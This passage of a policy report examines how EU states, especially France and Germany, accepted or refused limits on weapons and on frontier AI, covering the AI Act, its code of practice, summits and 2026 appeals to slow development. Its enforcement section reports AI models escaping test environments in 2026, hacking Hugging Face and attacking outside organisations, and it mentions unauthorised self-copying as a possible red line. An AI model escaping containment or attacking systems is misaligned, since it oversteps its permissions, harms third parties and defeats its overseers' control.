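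The remaining EU members responded mildly, at least in public. At their December 2025 meeting, the treaty's members adopted a report that expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. Some delegations acknowledged the departing countries' security concerns, while others argued that no military benefit could justify the harm. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the report was too weak. No EU government joined them. Abramson does not name any EU government as a critic or defender of the withdrawals, so it is hard to tell how France and Germany viewed them. But both stayed in the treaty, as did the other 20 EU members that do not border Russia.

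Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty. It notified the UN on 6 September 2024, and its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2025). NV's *Vilnius exits cluster munitions treaty, citing Russian threat* (2025) reports that the government argued that it needed every means of deterring an aggressor and that Russia used these weapons. The government also promised to collect unexploded submunitions as soon as possible after any fighting.

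Lithuania had no cluster munitions when it signed the ban in 2008, so joining required little of it. Withdrawing allowed it to acquire them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania's effective withdrawal* (2025) called the decision "unprecedented", as did the ICRC's *Reneging on cluster munitions ban endangers civilian lives and erodes IHL*.

The EU continues to support the cluster munitions treaty. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026), delivered in Geneva on 1 July, called for better implementation and more help for survivors but did not mention Lithuania's departure. The omission isn't surprising, since Lithuania could have vetoed a statement that criticised it.

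### What the European Defence Fund may not pay for

The EU's own binding rule on LAWS is in Article 10 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which established the European Defence Fund. The Fund has about €9.5 billion to spend on joint military research and development between 2021 and 2027. It may not pay for work on lethal autonomous weapons that lack "the possibility for meaningful human control" over choosing and attacking targets in strikes against people. *The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024) calls the regulation the first legally binding act at the international level to address autonomy in weapons explicitly.

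The wording allows a good deal. A weapon only has to offer "the possibility" of control, so the Fund could arguably pay for one that an operator can supervise but usually doesn't. The rule applies to strikes against humans, so it probably doesn't cover a munition like the Harpy, which targets radars. The regulation defines many terms, but not "meaningful human control". The Fund may also still support "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes", an exception that presumably covers a gun like Phalanx, which shoots down missiles.

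The rule is easier to enforce than a CCW protocol would be, because companies must satisfy it before they receive any money. Applicants assess the ethics of their own projects, and the European Commission then screens the proposals. Independent experts can help examine those that raise serious concerns, and the Commission must reject any proposal it finds ethically unacceptable.

EU lawmakers amended the European Defence Fund's regulation in December 2025 to let Ukraine take part, and they kept its bar on funding autonomous weapons. They did this during a war in which drones were central, so the bar seems to have fairly steady support. However, it is much easier to accept than a treaty, because it restricts only EU money. The Fund also runs only until the end of 2027, and any successor would need its own clause.

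### What separates acceptance from refusal

Four things might explain these decisions: how useful the weapon is to the state, whether the great powers join, how threatened the state feels by Russia, and whether there is already a treaty text to sign. The ratings in the next table are rough. Landmines appear twice because the circumstances changed.

| Limit | Military value of what states would lose | Which of the United States, Russia and China joined? | Perceived threat from Russia | Treaty text to sign? | Response in the EU |
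|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | All three | Low | Yes | All joined |
| Landmines, at first | Low for most members, high for Finland | None | Low for most members | Yes | All eventually joined |
| Landmines, 2025–2026 | High for Russia's neighbours | None | High for Russia's neighbours | Yes | Five left, 22 stayed |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Low for France and Germany after exemptions, higher for border states | None | High for most of Russia's neighbours | Yes | 19 of 27 signed |
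| Arms Trade Treaty | Low | China | Low | Yes | All joined |
| Nuclear ban | High for France and NATO allies | None | Moderate | Yes | Three joined |
| Explosive weapons | High | United States | High by 2022 | No | Most endorsed a declaration |

Military value is the explanation that best fits the record. France and Germany accepted binding limits on weapons they did not need, or when they could get exemptions for the weapons they found useful. They refused the nuclear ban, which offered them no exemption, and supported only a non-binding declaration on explosive weapons.

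Whether the great powers took part explains much less. France and Germany joined the landmine and cluster munitions treaties even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. This weakens the claim that the two would never accept a treaty on LAWS without those countries. The United States still influenced what they would accept, because they depended on it as an ally. In Vlaskamp's survey, 22 of the 30 people who answered the question thought that the United States had influenced the Oslo process through other countries, even though it took no part.

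Having a text to sign does not explain states' choices either, since all five treaty cases had one, including the nuclear ban. Drafting a text can still help, as it did with cluster munitions, because governments can see which of their weapons it would affect and bargain over the details. The lack of a treaty text on explosive weapons is hard to interpret. Governments had no treaty to join, but this was partly because some of them, like France and Germany, did not want one.

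The threat from Russia mainly explains why EU members responded differently to the same treaty. Lithuania was the only one of the five members bordering Russia to sign the cluster munitions ban in 2008, and it has since left. Of the other 22 members, 18 signed that year. None of the five is still in the landmine treaty, while all the other members are. Comparing members' responses to the same treaty is more reliable than comparing different treaties, because every government faced the same text and the same great powers stayed out.

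But geography is only part of the explanation. Greece and Cyprus did not sign the cluster munitions ban in 2008 either, which Vlaskamp attributes largely to their tense relations with Turkey. The same explanation does not work for Romania and Slovakia. Norway, which is outside the EU but also borders Russia, has stayed in both treaties. Russia's EU neighbours had the same borders when they joined the landmine treaty as when they left it, but they came to think an attack was more likely, and this made mines seem more valuable. Fear of Russia and military value are therefore overlapping explanations.

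Industrial interests seem to have mattered less. Almost half of the EU's members produced cluster munitions in 2006, but Vlaskamp found that most of these producers signed the ban. Several of the countries that refused to sign did not produce any.

These cases can't show which of the four factors was decisive. Even if each factor could only be high or low, there would be sixteen combinations, and six or seven cases would cover fewer than half of them. The factors also tend to occur together. For example, most EU members accepted the original landmine treaty when they neither needed mines nor felt threatened by Russia, so either could explain their decision. Campaigners also choose their targets partly by what armies might be willing to give up, which makes governments look more willing to accept limits than they would if the weapons were chosen at random.

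After a country gives up a weapon, it is also easy to decide that the weapon had little military value. In March 2005, Germany described cluster munitions as "a legitimate means of defense", and its stockpile contained tens of millions of submunitions. Anyone judging their military value from this would probably have expected Germany to refuse the ban it signed three years later.

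## What limits has Europe put on its own AI developers?

EU governments have accepted a binding law on the most capable AI models, though it does not limit how capable a model may become. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the developers of these models to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that do not comply. France and Germany voted for the Act after first trying to keep binding duties on such models out of it.

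### Which models face the strictest rules

The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Most of the models facing the strictest duties come from American companies, so Europe has limited foreign developers more than its own.

The law identifies "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" mainly by how much computation went into training them. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) multiplied by every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Take two models that each learn from 10 trillion tokens:

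- With 200 billion parameters, training takes 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold.
- With 50 billion parameters, it takes 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold.

The developer of the larger model must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. Computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount. The Commission can therefore amend the threshold without a new law.

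The threshold is not a cap on training. Developers may freely pass it, and doing so only brings extra duties.

### What developers must do

Article 55 of the Act adds four duties for these models. Developers must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do something dangerous;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, whether they come from the model's development, release or use;
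- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against theft and intrusion.

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can help a novice break into hospital networks. It must document the finding and reduce the risk, perhaps by training the model to refuse such requests and by watching for accounts that keep making them. It must also guard the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produced, because a thief could strip out the safeguards. If someone uses the model to attack a hospital, the developer must tell the AI Office. But it doesn't need permission to release the model, and it can start training a stronger one without waiting.

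The AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk. According to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, because 3 per cent of its turnover is only €3 million.

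The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled. This power is the closest thing in the Act to a condition on release, but the Commission would use it case by case, usually after a model was already on sale. The Act does not cap training or provide for a general halt. Of the four kinds of binding limit proposed for frontier AI, Europe has fully adopted only the least demanding, compulsory testing and reporting.

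The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

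### "Mandatory self-regulation"

The Commission's 2021 proposal paid little attention to general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament wanted binding duties on "foundation models", then the usual term for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. In November 2023, while the Parliament and the governments were negotiating the final text, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing such duties.

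They supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and rejected "un-tested norms", according to a Reuters report quoted by TechInformed. They argued that the Act should regulate the uses of AI because the danger came from those uses, not from the models themselves. On this view, a company selling software that ranks job applicants should face binding rules, but the company that trained the underlying model should not.

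"Mandatory self-regulation" seems to have meant that developers would have to follow a code whose contents the law would not specify. According to Agence Europe, they would have published data sheets with information about each model, its intended uses and the results of studies on bias. A European body would have drawn up guidelines. The code would have followed the principles of the G7's Hiroshima process, which also include identifying and reducing risks. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), the three governments wanted no sanctions at first but left room for penalties later if developers kept breaking the code.

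The governments said they wanted to protect innovation, but critics suspected they were protecting two companies, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which were building foundation models and had lobbied against the rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral. On 28 November, AI experts wrote to the German government with concerns about its position.

Both explanations may be right, since a government that worries about innovation will worry most about its own innovators. President Emmanuel Macron more or less combined the two that December, when he warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced. Party politics explains less, because the Greens, who had demanded a binding ban on autonomous weapons, ran the German economy ministry that helped write the paper.

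Reuters expected the three countries' agreement to speed up the negotiations (Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). But the Parliament did not give way on binding duties, and in December the negotiators settled on two levels of obligation. Developers of all general-purpose models would have to provide documentation and respect copyright, with some exemptions for open-source models. Only developers whose models posed a systemic risk would also have to test them, reduce risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The codes remained as a way for developers to show that they were complying with the law.

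France and Germany lost the argument about whether the duties should be binding. They won a good deal on scope, because nearly every European model of the time fell below the threshold. France held out until early February 2024, when ambassadors from all 27 member states endorsed the text. France, Germany and Italy have almost half of the EU's population, but a blocking minority needs at least four governments. The three needed only one more government to stop the Act, but chose to accept it.

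### How close is the parallel with 2017?

The 2023 paper appeared almost exactly six years after France and Germany proposed a declaration on autonomous weapons, and the two proposals look alike.

| Question | Autonomous weapons, 2017 | Foundation models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What did others want? | A treaty | Binding duties in the AI Act |
| What did France and Germany propose? | A political declaration, then a code of conduct | Codes of conduct for developers |
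| Why not binding rules? | A ban was premature, and states could not agree on what LAWS were | The rules were untested, and the risks lay in how people used AI |
| Who would have given technical guidance? | A committee of experts | A European governance body |
| What might have followed? | Further measures, once the debate had matured | Sanctions, if developers kept breaking the code |
| What happened? | No declaration in Geneva, and later eleven principles | Binding duties, with a voluntary code to help developers comply |

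In both cases, France and Germany argued that it was too early for binding rules and presented softer measures as a start. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that the codes of conduct were meant for an "interim period". Germany similarly described the declaration as a first step.

In 2017, though, a non-binding text might have brought in the United States and Russia, whose agreement any CCW treaty would have needed. The AI Act didn't need agreement from anyone outside the EU, and American developers would have to obey it to sell in Europe, whatever the US government thought. France and Germany therefore cannot have proposed self-regulation to bring in a reluctant great power.

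This makes the 2023 paper stronger evidence of a real dislike of binding rules, at least when they might burden a promising national industry. But the paper's objection was narrow, since the three governments still supported binding law on high-risk uses of AI. A few months later they accepted binding duties on the models as well. On autonomous weapons, France and Germany have so far only said that they are ready to negotiate.

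### The 2025 code of practice

The Act left the details of the new duties to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and a longer chapter on safety and security applies to those with systemic risk.

Developers that follow the safety chapter examine four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and promise to go ahead with a model only if its risk is no higher than that. They send the AI Office a report on each model. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a serious disruption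 of critical infrastructure within two.

The promise to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable could in principle stop a developer from releasing a model, or even from continuing to develop it. But the developer sets the level of acceptable risk and is the first to judge whether the model exceeds it, so a company under pressure from competitors may well decide that its model is safe enough.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply to every developer. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a company that doesn't follow an approved code to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". A signatory has a clearer way to show that it obeys the law, but the AI Office could still find it in breach. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they "do not grant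 a presumption of conformity".

Most leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, signed the EU's code of practice in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The big Chinese developers did not sign either.

Mistral and Aleph Alpha both signed the code. If France and Germany opposed binding duties mainly for their sake, the companies apparently found the result tolerable, or at least preferred the code to proving their compliance some other way. Even so, that same July, Mistral's chief executive joined the heads of more than forty European companies in asking for a two-year delay to much of the law.

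### The digital omnibus

The executives wanted to postpone the rules on both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Act's high-risk category covers AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The Commission refused, and the rules on general-purpose models took effect that August as planned.

On 18 November 2025, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany jointly called for a twelve-month delay to the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed a delay the next day as part of the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU technology law. It must have written the proposal before the summit, so France and Germany were supporting a change it had already planned. Other governments and many businesses had also asked for a pause.

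The EU adopted the changes to the AI Act in July 2026. The rules for most high-risk uses will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The changes also move machinery largely out of the Act and into its own safety law, which presumably suits German manufacturers, and weaken companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI.

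Other changes made the Act stricter. The regulation bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It puts the AI Office in charge of most applications, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own model. When investigating them, the Office can inspect business premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

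Neither the duties for models with systemic risk nor the threshold changed. Lawfare notes that the delay doesn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The Commission lost its power to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU, but this is a minor change and the only one that affects these models.

Governments therefore postponed rules that would have burdened thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, but kept those that burden a small number of mostly American developers. This resembles their record on weapons, where they have accepted limits most readily when they had little to lose. But the duties on frontier models were already in force, and most of the companies concerned had agreed to a code for meeting them, so there was less reason to postpone those duties. Alarm about that summer's accidents cannot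 explain the decisions, because the Parliament and the Council made them in June and the first accident became public in July.

### The first enforcement cases

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

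The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

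The Commission soon took a harder tone. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, the AI Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a summary of a Euronews report (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

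Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked the companies for information and was assessing their replies. It had not yet fined a frontier developer or withdrawn a model.

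Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the models escaped during tests. But it also requires developers to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

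A frontier model may be most dangerous during development, before its makers know what it can do or have finished adding safeguards. If the exemption is read to cover that period, a developer could run a very capable model internally for months with few duties under the Act. A cap or a halt would have to apply at this stage, so this reading would leave European law even further from imposing either.

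### Why the Act leaves out the military

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Act therefore places no limits on autonomous weapons. The European Defence Fund's rules do limit them, but only in projects that the Fund pays for.

The word "exclusively" matters for frontier AI because one model can have both civilian and military customers. Suppose a company offers a model to the public and to the French defence ministry, which uses it to build a system for choosing targets. The company still has to test the model and report incidents because it sells the model on the civilian market, but the targeting system is exempt. If the ministry later lent that system to a civilian police force for ordinary police work, the Act would apply to that use.

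A model that a company trained solely for an army is a harder case. The exclusion mentions only AI systems, not models, but Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security in general, and a government would surely rely on that protection.

The Commission's first draft, in 2021, excluded purely military systems. In December 2022 the member states widened the exclusion in their common negotiating position to cover defence and national security. France was among the strongest supporters of the wider exclusion. Some members of the Parliament resisted it because they feared that governments would use "national security" to excuse intrusive surveillance. The governments had a legal argument, since the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, but they also insisted on exempting private companies, which the treaties did not obviously require.

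France opposed binding rules on frontier models in 2023 but gave way within months. It kept the exclusion for military AI, which other governments wanted too. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also leaves out national defence.

The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion partly by calling public international law the more appropriate framework for AI "in the context of the use of lethal force". EU governments approved that wording in May 2024. The Geneva talks had produced no binding rules on autonomous weapons by then, and they still had not done so more than two years later.

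## How has Europe answered calls for international limits on frontier AI?

European governments have signed several international texts on frontier AI since 2023. In the latest, they call for compulsory testing, shared reports of serious incidents and perhaps a new international institution. They have not called for a cap on training or a halt in any of the texts. When the heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, French and German officials objected. Europe has backed only one binding international text on AI, a Council of Europe convention, which requires little of the companies that build frontier models.

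| Text | France | Germany | EU | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Signed | Signed | Signed | None |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | Signed | Signed | Signed | None |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Through the EU | Through the EU | Signed | Binding on states that ratify |
| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Absent at launch | Signed | Commission president signed | None |
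| Paris Call (November 2026) | Signed | Not listed | Not listed | None |

### Four summits

Britain devoted the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to the dangers of the most capable models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as did the EU. The signatories acknowledged that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they set no rules. Later that month France, Germany and Italy circulated their paper against binding duties on foundation models, although all three had signed the declaration.

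The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced firmer promises, but they came from companies. Sixteen developers, including Mistral, promised to define the levels of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. On paper this is a conditional halt, but each company chooses its own levels and nobody can enforce the promise.

France hosted the third summit, jointly with India, on 10 and 11 February 2025 and shifted the focus away from the dangers that had filled the Bletchley agenda. It called the meeting the AI Action Summit and gave it five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The dangers discussed at Bletchley now came under "trust". President Emmanuel Macron announced about €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission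 president, set out a plan to mobilise €200 billion across Europe. A new foundation for public-interest AI started with $400 million.

About sixty countries, along with the EU, signed the final statement. They agreed that AI should be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe and sustainable, and that countries should cooperate on governing it. The statement praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there, but it added no new ones on dangerous models. A government could sign it without changing a single law. (The declaration on AI in weapons was a separate text from the same summit.)

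The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Britain said it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, so Britain objected partly because the text had too little substance. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit. France had removed nearly everything that might burden a developer and still did not get American support, although China and India signed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

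In France's defence, the new American administration was unlikely to accept a stricter text, and the AI Act's duties for frontier models were due to take effect six months later anyway. But as host, France had a good deal of control over the summit's agenda and chose to discuss investment.

India called the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. The United States and Britain endorsed its declaration, which relies on voluntary cooperation and is more about spreading the benefits of AI than limiting models.

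### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the EU. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed that day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. France and Germany have not signed separately because the EU signed for its members.

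Parties to the convention must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to retirement. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. Parties must also assess risks and give people a way to challenge decisions that affect their rights. If a tax office used a model to choose whom to investigate, for example, the government would have to check beforehand whether the model discriminates, tell people that the office uses it, and let anyone it wrongly singled out complain to a body with the power to act.

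These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For other companies, each party chooses whether to apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. This choice was a compromise with American negotiators, who had wanted to leave the private sector out altogether. It matters for frontier AI because private companies build nearly all the leading models. Two countries can both comply with the convention while one regulates its developers strictly and the other mostly issues guidance.

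The convention also has exemptions that are central to the debate about frontier models. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model that broke out of a test and attacked a hospital might well meet that condition, but a company quietly training a much more capable model probably would not.

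One article requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights. Because the duty is only to consider restrictions, and only on uses, a government could fulfil it without ever limiting how capable a model may become. The Munich Draft, a rival text initiated by legal scholars and policymakers in Germany, would have explicitly prohibited mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, but it was never the German government's position.

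The convention does not yet bind its signatories. It takes effect about three months after five of them, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU intends to comply mainly through the AI Act, so ratifying would require little new from it. European support for the convention is therefore good evidence that Europe will accept a treaty that matches its own law, but very weak evidence that it would accept a stricter one.

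### Red lines and the United Nations

On 22 September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures, ten of them Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Three non-profits, including the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), coordinated the appeal. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced it at the UN General Assembly.

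A red line can forbid a use of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, or a behaviour, such as a model copying itself onto other computers without permission. The second kind would restrict what developers may build, and they would have to show before release that their model could not or would not behave that way. The appeal gave both bans as examples, along with one on lethal autonomous weapons, but left the choice to governments. It also asked for strong enforcement by an independent body.

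The best-known European signatories included Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Serving European lawmakers also supported the appeal, but none of these supporters could commit a government. The American government responded within days, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to exert central control over AI.

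European governments have supported a milder approach at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue between governments. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. The panel's forty experts summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits every year, but they may not prescribe policy. Neither the panel nor the dialogue deals with military AI. When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

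A panel like this could make limits easier to negotiate later, because governments that disagree about the facts will rarely agree on a rule. But supporting it requires a European government to give up almost nothing, and one that never wanted a binding limit could support it just as readily.

### "Slow down"

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. European governments had no particular need to reply, because the letter was addressed to Washington.

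They found it harder to ignore Amodei, who called for a slowdown in September. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that he wanted outside evaluators and a waiver from competition law so companies could coordinate on safety. She adds that Europe had put much of this into law in August 2025, which Amodei did not mention.

France's economy and finance minister, Roland Lescure, sharply criticized Amodei's proposal as obviously self-interested, saying it would make everyone behind the leaders slow down so that the leaders could stay first, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Germany's digital ministry considered it unrealistic to stop AI development when Europe needed digital sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology, according to a summary of a Reuters report by the Chinese site IT Home. Amodei had asked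 for a slower pace and opposes a general pause, so the ministry was rejecting more than he had proposed.

Von der Leyen was less hostile. On 16 September she said that the EU's AI law let Europe influence how the world handled the risks. She had also made a pledge about curtailing AI, but Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) questioned whether the EU could achieve it.

European companies mostly shared Lescure's suspicion. In *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, Reuters reported that Mistral and others accused their American rivals of using safety to entrench their dominance (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026). Black Forest Labs, a German start-up, objected to artificial thresholds that separate large laboratories from newcomers. The head of Germany's AI industry association thought the debate pointless for European companies, which had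 to catch up first. Clément Delangue, who runs the American company Hugging Face, wanted AI development to speed up but agreed with Amodei that AI companies should have independent evaluators inside them.

Whether Lescure's objection is a good one depends on whom the limit would apply to. Suppose the leading American developer is a year ahead of Mistral. If every company stopped work for six months, the American company would still be a year ahead afterward. If the limit applied only to models more capable than any that exist today, Mistral could keep working during those six months and halve the gap. A limit at the frontier would therefore tend to help companies that are behind, at least until they reached the frontier themselves.

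Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes limits closer to the second kind. It suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, and letting governments block risky training. Those rules would affect the leaders first. The essay also calls for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, which could burden small companies more, because a thorough evaluation costs about the same regardless of the developer's wealth.

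The competition waiver is a more serious problem. If a few large companies are allowed to agree on how fast to develop AI, they may also find it easier to agree on things that harm their customers or competitors. Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, argued that companies that define what is dangerous, choose their own inspectors and ask for exemptions from competition law are not really being regulated. His argument supports having governments run the scheme rather than having no scheme.

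### Germany signs and France does not

On 21 September, three days after the Reuters report, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has the full text, which asks for three things:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
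- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed for Germany and von der Leyen for the Commission. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the appeal at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Eight of the countries were EU members: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Estonia and Latvia had been unenthusiastic about a treaty on autonomous weapons, whereas Austria, which has pressed for one since 2018, was not on the list.

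A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 signatory countries. France had not signed, and neither had Britain, the United States, China, Japan or India. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that week that he hoped to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20.

Merz's signature carries more weight than his digital ministry's comment to a news agency, but the two are compatible, because a government can think a halt unrealistic and still want compulsory tests. Germany gave up very little by signing, since the first request would mainly extend the AI Act's testing duty to companies elsewhere.

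The appeal's wording is also softer than it first appears. It calls on companies to adopt protocols that include mandatory testing, but does not call on governments to require it by law. Its third request goes furthest beyond existing law, but uses only the verb "explore".

Suppose the new institution had set a threshold at the point where a model could carry out a major cyberattack without human help, and a company announced that its latest model had passed it. Under the appeal, the institution would call governments together to discuss what to do, and the company could keep training in the meantime. The meeting could be very useful in a crisis, but the threshold would limit capability only if the governments decided that it should.

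### The Paris Call

Macron held his own meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, seven weeks after the Nordic appeal. About fifty people took part in person or by video, including Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration that companies and governments signed together.

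The list of governments grew after the event. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, named six the next day: France, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Canada and Bahrain. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the same text under another title, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Germany and the European Commission are on neither list. Only three EU members signed, and two of them, Finland and the Netherlands, had also signed in September. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

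The governments and companies made three main commitments. They would build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish all but the sensitive results. They would ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. And they would share warnings of serious incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

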